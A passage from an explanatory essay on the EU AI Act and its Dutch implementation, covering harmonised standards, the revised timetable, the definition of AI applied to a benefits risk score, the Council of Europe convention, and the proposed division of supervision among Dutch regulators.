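The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) gives it a specific power over personal data, but the treaties contain no such power for AI. The legislature therefore relied mainly on Article 114 TFEU, which lets it harmonise national rules for the sake of the internal market. Meuwese and Wolswinkel call the resulting choice of product-safety law second best. That choice also made it hard to answer the common criticism that AI is not really a product. A lift is finished when it leaves the factory, whereas several companies may develop, fine-tune and build on an AI model one after another.

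This explains the internal-market basis better than it explains the product-safety form. The EU also based the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, on Article 114, and that law does not treat platforms as products. The Commission had a choice of models and took a familiar one, which Meuwese called "a very standard toolbox" in the interview.

In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) warn that combining product safety with fundamental rights can fail if lawmakers ignore the structural differences between the two traditions. One difference is the position of the person affected. In 2022 Meuwese and Wolswinkel noted that individuals were almost absent from the proposed Act, which gave them no rights like those in the GDPR. The final Act lets anyone who suspects an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Article 86 also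 gives people a right to an explanation from a deployer that uses a high-risk system in a decision about them. Meuwese and Wolswinkel think both rights fit a law like the GDPR better than a product-safety law.

National courts have already asked the Court of Justice of the EU about the right to an explanation in Article 86. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, found two such references, C-806/24 and C-245/25. Smith thinks neither can succeed under Article 86 yet, partly because of timing.

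### Self-assessment and harmonised standards

Software for ranking job applicants, for example, is high-risk under the Act. A company that sells it must manage the system's risks throughout its life, check its training data, write technical documentation, and design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight. Before selling the software, the company must carry out a conformity assessment to establish that it meets the Act's requirements. Providers of most stand-alone systems do this assessment themselves. If AI is a safety component of a regulated product, an outside body assesses it as part of assessing the whole product. An outside body may also have to assess some biometric systems.

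The requirements are broad. The proposal demanded error-free and complete data, which Meuwese and Wolswinkel thought unrealistic. The final text requires data to be as free of errors as possible, without defining how many errors are too many. A provider can find an answer in a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. If the ranking software meets the standard, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act.

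Meuwese and Wolswinkel therefore say that the real harmonisation happens in the writing of these standards, which give the Act's requirements their practical meaning. National legislatures do not write the standards, and they cannot restrict AI systems within the Act's scope unless the Act allows it. Governments can encourage their authorities to join the standards committees and can raise an objection with the Commission if a finished standard falls short, but neither gives a parliament much control. Industry, small businesses and consumer organisations can all take part in the committees, but in 2022 Meuwese and Wolswinkel had already reported fears that providers would steer the process to suit themselves, especially if consumers were poorly represented.

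### The timetable after the digital omnibus

The standards were due in spring 2025 and came too late for companies to prepare. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law. The August 2026 date in the 2024 article is therefore out of date for these rules. The main dates are now:

| Rules | Date of application |
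|---|---|
| Banned practices in the 2024 text | February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in the eight listed fields | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2028 |

### Where national law keeps room

National legislatures have the most freedom to regulate how organisations use AI. The Act seems to harmonise providers' duties completely, and Meuwese and Wolswinkel see little room for a country to ban more kinds of AI system. But for high-risk systems, the Act expressly preserves deployers' other duties under national law. A Dutch authority that uses such a system remains bound by the Awb, and the Dutch legislature can add requirements compatible with EU law.

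There is also room in several other places:

- Defence and national security are outside the Act.
- Countries may adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers.
- Each country decides whether to allow its police real-time biometric identification, within the limits of the Act.
- Algorithms that do not meet the definition of an AI system are outside the Act.
- Countries must designate supervisors and set rules on penalties.

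The Act harmonises the transparency duties for low-risk AI, but Meuwese and Wolswinkel think it leaves open whether national law can impose other kinds of duties.

The Awb amendment that Meuwese proposed with Al Khatib and others would fit within what the AI Act leaves open, because the amendment does not regulate the design of the software.

### The definition, tested on a benefits risk score

The 2021 proposal defined AI by a list of techniques that included statistical methods in general. Many critics, including the Dutch government, found this too broad. Others wanted to regulate every algorithm used in a risky field, whatever the technique. The final definition is close to the OECD's. It covers machine-based systems that work with some degree of autonomy and infer from their input how to generate output, such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble,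 excludes systems that carry out operations automatically using rules defined only by people.

Suppose a benefits office wants software to choose which applications its staff should check. In the first version, officials write the rules. An application gets three points for a recent change of address and five for unusually high childcare costs, and staff check everything above seven. The computer only adds up the points, so the system is very probably not AI under the Act. A very elaborate set of rules might still count as AI, because the recital also mentions systems that reason from knowledge people have encoded.

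In the second version, the office trains a model on old applications to find which characteristics went with errors. This is an AI system, but the Act does not normally ban it. The ban on predicting crime covers only criminal offences, because the European Parliament failed to extend it to administrative ones. The ban on social scoring would be hard to apply if the office derived the score from benefits files and used it only to select benefit applications, unless the resulting treatment was disproportionate. The model would be high-risk, since benefits are an essential service. The office could not avoid this classification by arguing that staff make the final decision, because under the Act a system in one of the listed fields is always high-risk if it profiles people.

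When negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the Dutch broadcaster NOS quoted the Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak as saying that the technical things that made the benefits scandal possible were now banned. Meuwese and Wolswinkel cite this as an example of the assumption that the Act's definition covers all algorithms. The claim is wrong for both versions of the risk score, because the Act does not regulate the first and permits the second under conditions. Banning either version would not have changed the all-or-nothing reading of the benefit rules, and using nationality as a risk indicator was already unlawful without the Act.

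Some cases fall between the two versions. A statistician could calculate the best weights from old files, and an official could then type them into a fixed list. A person would have written the rule, but the data would have determined its content. The Commission issued guidelines on the definition in February 2025, as Houthoff's *Artificial Intelligence Act update* (2025) reports, but only the Court of Justice can settle such cases. Meuwese and Wolswinkel expect someone to ask the Court eventually, and they would like more debate about the definition in the meantime. This matters because an authority could avoid the high-risk rules by having officials write down a list that discriminates just as much.

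### Over-compliance and avoidance

Meuwese and Wolswinkel end their 2024 article with two warnings. Organisations that are unsure whether a system counts as AI may, as a precaution, follow rules that do not apply to them, as happened with the GDPR. Or they may avoid AI altogether, mainly because they do not know what being a deployer will involve.

The second warning has some support. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) refers to a growing body of studies and surveys in which unclear rules make organisations hesitate. But hesitating to use AI is weaker than avoiding it, and the hesitation may disappear once standards and guidance exist. For a public authority, it may even be desirable, because a benefits office that postpones a risk model when it cannot work out its duties may prevent another scandal.

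The Act's chapter on innovation is meant to make such organisations more confident. It requires every country to have at least one regulatory sandbox, alone or with other countries, where developers can test a system under an authority's supervision. After a long debate that the Netherlands helped to start, the legislature also allowed real-world tests of high-risk systems outside a sandbox, under strict conditions. Meuwese and Wolswinkel observed that the Dutch were treating their planned sandbox mainly as a help desk for legal questions, and less as a place to test innovative systems. This approach does little for invention, but it fairly directly addresses the uncertainty behind both warnings.

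Industry critics think the Act is too burdensome. Waag Futurelab's *By regulating AI we can prevent harm* (2025) reports that 44 chief executives asked the Commission for a two-year delay in July 2025. In Science|Business' *EU is 'losing the narrative battle' over AI Act, says UN adviser*, the AI researcher Holger Hoos saw reason to worry about a very negative impact on parts of Europe's AI sector. By contrast, Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung's *The European Union's AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act leaves crucial regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight or redress, and may deliver far less than it promises.

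In 2022 Meuwese and Wolswinkel invoked the unwritten wisdom that a legislature is roughly on course when both sides complain about equally. This is a poor test here because both complaints can be true, as when a provider spends heavily on documentation that no outsider checks. Their 2024 analysis is more critical of the legislature. They write that product-safety law was at least supposed to put the burden on industry in a form that industry could handle, and that the added complexity has put this justification at risk.

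### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU with 46 member states, opened its own treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Presno Linera and Meuwese (2025), in *Regulating AI from Europe*, compare it with the AI Act. The two define AI in almost the same way, and both exclude simple rule-based systems, but their structures have little in common. The Act has 113 articles, mostly addressed to providers and deployers, and provides for heavy fines. The treaty has 36 articles addressed to states, which may choose how to achieve the results it prescribes.

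Presno Linera and Meuwese find that the convention has the "truer" form of risk-based regulation. The Act has to fix its risk categories in advance so that providers know what they must do to enter the market. The convention requires states to ensure ongoing assessment of systems' actual and potential effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This duty is not limited to high-risk systems, so it could cover a harmful system that the Act's lists missed.

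The convention may add little within the EU. An early draft would have required every state to be able to ban harmful systems, which EU members could not have promised because the Act harmonises the bans. The final text only requires states to consider whether a ban is needed. EU members apply EU rules among themselves, and the EU's position is that they will implement the convention exclusively through the Act and other EU law. Presno Linera and Meuwese nevertheless think the convention can strengthen protection, for instance if a country finds that following a standard under the Act is not enough to meet its obligations under the convention.

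Meuwese had been more optimistic in her earlier interview. She expected the treaty to make it much easier for people to obtain justice if their municipality discriminated against them with an AI system that met the EU's requirements. The final treaty offers less than that. It has no court of its own, and in many countries national courts must first decide whether its provisions are precise enough for people to rely on, although the European Court of Human Rights may use it to interpret existing rights. The European Parliament has since approved the treaty by 455 votes to 101, according to Digital Watch's *EU approves signature of global AI framework*. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* points out that its importance outside Europe will depend on ratifications there.

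### Interpretation before the courts

Authoritative judgments on the Act are probably years away, so other people will decide what it means in practice. Meuwese studies these people in "The Artificial Intelligence Act in Action" (AIAction), a project she has led with Francien Dechesne since January 2026. The project aims to learn what good legislation requires in fields where statistical and computational reasoning dominate, according to Leiden University's *Funding for research on AI Act* (2025).

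Meuwese sets out the approach in *Non-judicial interpretation of AI regulation*. She proposes to study the texts people produce in four places where they are already interpreting the Act: training courses on the Act, the Dutch sandbox, the Dutch interior ministry's framework for government algorithms (the *Algoritmekader*), and the algoprudence of civil society organisations. One such organisation, Algorithm Audit, has published a guide with three questions that help organisations determine whether they have an AI system.

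A court can reject any of these interpretations, but by then they may be hard to undo. If trainers teach thousands of officials that every spreadsheet is AI, over-compliance will become routine long before a judge considers the definition. The interpreters also have their own interests. A training company can sell more courses if the law seems difficult, and a deployer benefits from reading its duties narrowly. The people the systems make predictions about have no obvious place in a training course or a sandbox, so of the four sites, algoprudence seems the most likely to consider their interests.

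## Who should supervise AI in the Netherlands

The AI Act leaves most of its enforcement to national authorities, and each country chooses its own. The Dutch debate about who should supervise algorithms began before the Act was proposed. Meuwese and Wolswinkel report that, after the benefits scandal, a large share of political parties called for an "algorithm watchdog", a public body that would look specifically at how organisations use algorithms. They rely on Meuwese's February 2021 review of what election manifestos said about algorithmic decision-making, published two months before the Commission proposed the Act. Meuwese repeated the review for the 2023 election. The coalition agreement of December 2021 took up the idea in two sentences, which promised legal checks on algorithms for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness, and an "algorithm supervisor" to watch over them.

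### One watchdog or many

The best argument for a single supervisor is that expertise is scarce. Few people can examine how a trained model works, find out what data went into it and test whether it treats some groups worse than others. Much of that work is the same whether the model ranks job applicants or benefit claims. A team that does it every week gets good at it, which is unlikely if twenty regulators each hire one data scientist. Meuwese and Wolswinkel cite Van Bruggen and Beckers for the view that a general supervisor can build technical knowledge more easily. A single body could also settle on one reading of the law and notice systems that no sector regulator considers its responsibility.

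The Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), which advises the Dutch government, takes the other side. In 2021 it called AI a "system technology", comparable to the steam engine or the computer, with applications so diverse that their implications sometimes cannot be compared. On this view, a regulator most needs to understand the setting in which AI is used. An error rate that is tolerable in a model choosing restaurants for hygiene inspections may be unacceptable in one choosing families for fraud investigations, and a specialist in neural networks has no special insight into either setting.

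Sector regulators also had powers already. In 2019 the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners found no legal gaps in supervisors' powers over government algorithms, and advised against a separate supervisor for the time being. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022) summarises its reasoning that an algorithm is only a means by which an authority does its job, so whoever supervises the job can supervise the algorithm. The benefits scandal is a difficult case for this argument, because the Dutch data protection authority, the AP, had the power to act on the benefits office's use of nationality but reached its finding only in July 2020. This suggests that staff and attention matter at least as much as the division of powers.

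In 2022, Meuwese and Wolswinkel left open who should supervise AI. They pointed out that the proposed Act required national supervisors to have enough technological expertise, staff and money, but did not specify what to call them or where to put them. EU law therefore did not require a new watchdog, and the Dutch legislature could involve several bodies that already dealt with AI. They advised that, before carrying out the coalition's plan, the incoming cabinet should listen to those who wanted to spread responsibility.

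Their reading of the proposal was slightly generous, because its default was one authority per country, and a country needed organisational and administrative reasons to appoint more. The final text dropped that condition, and Article 70 requires at least one market surveillance authority and allows several. (Their 2024 article cites Article 69 for this, but that article is about access to a pool of experts.) The Dutch had pushed for allowing several authorities in the negotiations, according to a parliamentary briefing that Meuwese and Wolswinkel mention in a footnote.

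### Power above and below the national supervisor

Meuwese and Wolswinkel made two further points in 2022 that make the dispute less important. First, they agreed with the legal scholar Corien Prins that the proposal added a European layer of supervision, to which the cabinet seemed to pay little attention. A European AI Board, chaired by the Commission, would bring together the heads of the national supervisors and the EU's own data protection supervisor. Second, they thought that letting the member states impose the penalties would do little to reduce the proposal's centralising effect, given all its coordination procedures.

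Under Article 65 of the final Act, the Board has one representative per member state, and one of them chairs it instead of the Commission. But the Commission gained its own AI Office and the exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The prediction of centralisation therefore held up for the largest AI companies, though through these powers rather than the chair. It holds much less well for a municipality's fraud model, which national authorities still supervise.

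The other point was that supervision relies largely on providers supervising themselves. Whether there is one national supervisor or ten, they will mostly get involved after an AI system is already in use, and they will depend on complaints, incident reports and tips from other regulators to decide which of thousands of systems to inspect.

### The AP as coordinator

The watchdog that started work in January 2023 was more modest than the manifestos had suggested. The government gave the AP a coordinating task and a budget of €1 million in 2023, €2 million in 2024, €3 million in 2025 and €3.6 million a year from 2026. In *Inrichting algoritmetoezicht*, a study for the interior ministry on ways to organise algorithm supervision, Nas and Ouburg (2022) estimated very roughly that €1 million would pay for 6.5 full-time posts. They counted at least 22 existing supervisors with which these staff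 would have to work.

The AP agreed with the ministry that it would collect and analyse signs of cross-sector risks, help supervisors work together, and encourage them to explain the rules jointly. Supervisors kept their existing powers. As coordinator, the AP could warn the health inspectorate about a hospital's algorithm, but it could not order the inspectorate to investigate or fine the hospital. It could impose fines only under the laws it already enforced, chiefly the GDPR, when an algorithm processed personal data unlawfully. It received a separate €2.61 million a year for that work.

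The coordinator did not handle complaints either. One of Nas and Ouburg's scenarios had included a complaints desk, which they thought would help people assert their rights. Experts whom the ministry consulted in November 2022 disliked the idea because of the cost and because citizens already faced a confusing number of desks. Many of them also said that there could not be a single supervisor for algorithms and AI. The cabinet largely accepted this case for spreading responsibility, as Meuwese and Wolswinkel had asked.

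This was a sensible use of a small budget, but it did little for the people whose treatment had prompted the demand. Nas and Ouburg acknowledged that the first year's money would not visibly improve the supervision of algorithms. For a parent whom a risk model had wrongly singled out, the main change would have been that a new body might report on the problem.

In 2024 Meuwese and Wolswinkel wrote that the AP seemed to have the best credentials to become market surveillance authority under the AI Act, since it already presented itself as the coordinating supervisor. Other regulators would keep a role, especially for AI in products they already inspected, such as lifts. This was more a forecast than a recommendation, and they based it on the AP's position without assessing how well it had done the job.

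### The draft implementing act

The cabinet asked the AP and the RDI, the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, to advise on the system with the other supervisors involved. It then adopted most of their advice. The AP is to receive much of the work, and its chair, Aleid Wolfsen, told Security Management that he was pleased.

On 20 April 2026 the government published the draft *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie* for six weeks of public consultation. The accompanying letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, 2026), explains why the government chose ten existing bodies as market surveillance authorities.

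| Systems or practices | Proposed supervisor |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | AP, with a role for the financial markets authority (AFM) at financial institutions |
| Biometrics, education, employment, public benefits and services, emergency services, law enforcement, migration, democratic processes | AP |
| Critical infrastructure | RDI or the transport inspectorate |
| Credit scoring, and pricing of life and health insurance | AFM and the central bank for financial services, AP for the rest |
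| Courts | Procurator general at the Supreme Court; president of the Administrative Jurisdiction Division for the Division's own systems |
| AI in regulated products | Five inspectorates, each for the products it already supervises |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | AP, with the financial supervisors for financial institutions |

The cabinet's proposal partly satisfies both sides of the old dispute. Banks, toy makers and lift manufacturers will deal with regulators who already know their sectors. Where no existing regulator covered the field, the cabinet preferred to pool expertise at the AP, because otherwise several bodies would each have to learn about AI and market surveillance from scratch. That is reasonable, but it means setting aside the context argument in the fields where context is hardest to judge. The labour inspectorate, for example, would supervise AI in professional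 machinery, while the AP would supervise software that selects job applicants. The cabinet recognises the problem and expects the AP to make agreements with regulators who know the field.

The AP would also keep AI supervision separate from its privacy work. One board member, who may not be the chair, would be responsible for the AI Act, and no decision under it would be valid without that member's vote. The staff would be separate too, apart from support services. The cabinet wants AI supervision to have the same status as privacy supervision. Yet it chose the AP partly for its experience with the GDPR, and a risk score built on personal data raises questions under both laws.

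The RDI and the AP would jointly coordinate the other authorities, and the RDI would also be the central contact point for the public and the Commission. The bill itself assigns the RDI's tasks to the minister of economic affairs, for whom the RDI works. The AP, an independent body, would therefore share coordination with part of a ministry.

### Fines and fundamental rights

The draft would let inspectors obtain AI systems under a false identity and enter a home with a judge's permission. The authorities could order an organisation to correct a system or take it off the market, and could fine the organisation up to the maximums in Article 99 of the AI Act. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a company that uses a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. The supervisors of the courts would have none of the draft's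 enforcement powers, because the AI Act forbids supervision that interferes with judicial independence.

Conventus Law describes the government's aim as "pure and low-burden" implementation, without extra national requirements. But the draft is stricter on penalties than it could have been. Article 99 of the AI Act sets maximum fines for a list of duties, and Article 3.7 of the draft adds the fundamental rights assessment and the right to an explanation. The AI Act lets each country decide how far to fine its own government, but the draft makes no exception for public authorities, so a municipality that skipped the assessment could be fined.

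The fundamental-rights authorities are separate from the ten supervisors. They are existing bodies that protect rights such as equal treatment. The Dutch list consists of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the AP in its privacy role and four offices within the judiciary. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, they can obtain the documentation on a high-risk system when they need it for their work. If the documentation is not enough to establish whether someone has violated fundamental rights, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. The draft adds rules on how they cooperate and exchange data, but does not let them impose fines.

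Meuwese published an article on the draft in the Dutch legislation journal *RegelMaat* in 2026.

### A complaint about a municipal system

Suppose the act is in force in 2028 and a municipality uses a company's software, trained on old files, to choose which people on social assistance to re-examine. The software selects a man, the municipality then reduces his payments, and he suspects that the software picks out people from his neighbourhood.

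He first has to know that the software exists. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system in one of the listed fields makes or helps to make decisions about them. A municipality might argue, however, that selecting a file is not part of deciding it. If he finds out, he can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. For public benefits, that authority is the AP. If he does not know which authority to contact, he can ask the RDI.

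The complaint goes to the AP's AI Act staff, who must take it into account in their supervision, but the Act does not entitle him to a decision on it. Under the GDPR, by contrast, the AP must deal with his complaint and tell him the outcome, and he can go to court if it does not. He would do well to complain under both laws, in which case two separate parts of the AP may examine the same model.

If the AP investigates, it can ask the municipality for its logs and its fundamental rights assessment, and the company for its technical documentation. If it finds a risk to fundamental rights, it must inform and cooperate with the relevant fundamental-rights authorities, here probably the Institute for Human Rights. If the tests show that the model does select his neighbourhood far too often because the company trained it on skewed files, the AP can fine the company and order it to correct or withdraw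 the software. It can also fine the municipality if nobody competent was overseeing the system. Even if both had followed all the rules, Article 82 would allow the AP to demand measures against a system that still endangers people's rights.

None of this restores his payments, so he still has to contest the municipality's decision under the Awb, probably long before the AP has finished. If the software only applied rules that officials had written, the AI Act would probably not cover it, and he could rely only on the GDPR and his objection.

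### The sandbox as a help desk

In 2024, Meuwese and Wolswinkel saw the planned Dutch sandbox as a help desk, and that approach has since become official policy. According to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, the sandbox will offer legal and technical advice from supervisors, but no technical infrastructure or data. The supervisors cannot suspend any rules.

The draft makes all the market surveillance authorities jointly responsible for setting up the sandbox. Each would advise on the kinds of system it supervises and could limit how many applicants it takes. If the advice is free, it may be worth more to a small company than a test server, particularly because it comes from the company's future inspector and the Act protects participants from its fines if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the guidance in good faith. However, the draft allows the minister to introduce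 a fee.

### Objections from parliament

The Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026) collects written questions to the government about the plan from five parliamentary groups. Several questions were about uniformity. The Christian democratic CDA asked how citizens and companies would know which supervisor to approach. The right-wing JA21 asked how the AP and the RDI could enforce coordination, and who would take the lead where powers overlapped. The liberal VVD complained that the cabinet had explained but not justified its choice to spread supervision. It also asked whether the whole of the Netherlands could become a sandbox.

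The VVD's complaint about the missing justification is too harsh, because the cabinet did argue that organisations benefit from dealing with supervisors they know. JA21's questions are harder to answer. The draft lets the authorities share information and requires them to conclude a cooperation protocol, in which they must agree on interpretations of the Act's terms that are as uniform as possible. But it does not let the AP or the RDI overrule another supervisor, so a disagreement between the central bank and the AP about what counts as an AI system could last until a court decides.

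Funding is another worry. The cabinet has left open whether the authorities will get extra money or have to shift resources from other work. The left-wing PRO group believes the new tasks will cost considerably more, and fears that the AP will have to choose between its duties.

The groups also objected to the delay. Countries had to designate their authorities by August 2025, and the cabinet openly accepted that it would be late because it wanted to design the system carefully. PRO called this a pattern with digital legislation, and the VVD asked whether the Commission might start infringement proceedings. As the cabinet noted in its letter, the AI Act's obligations apply directly even without a Dutch act, but the supervisors formally receive their task and powers under the AI Act only when the Dutch law takes effect. The bans already apply. In the meantime, the AP can act against a manipulative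 system if it misuses personal data, and the consumer authority can act if it misleads consumers. If a banned system does neither, both authorities may be unable to act against it.

The ministry's Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering planned to put the bill to the cabinet around the summer of 2026. The Council of State would then advise on it. The government can submit the bill to parliament only after it has dealt with that advice and secured all the funding, and both chambers must then approve it. Even on that schedule, the act could hardly take effect before 2027. The delay may not harm the man on social assistance, because the high-risk rules for benefits systems apply only from December 2027.
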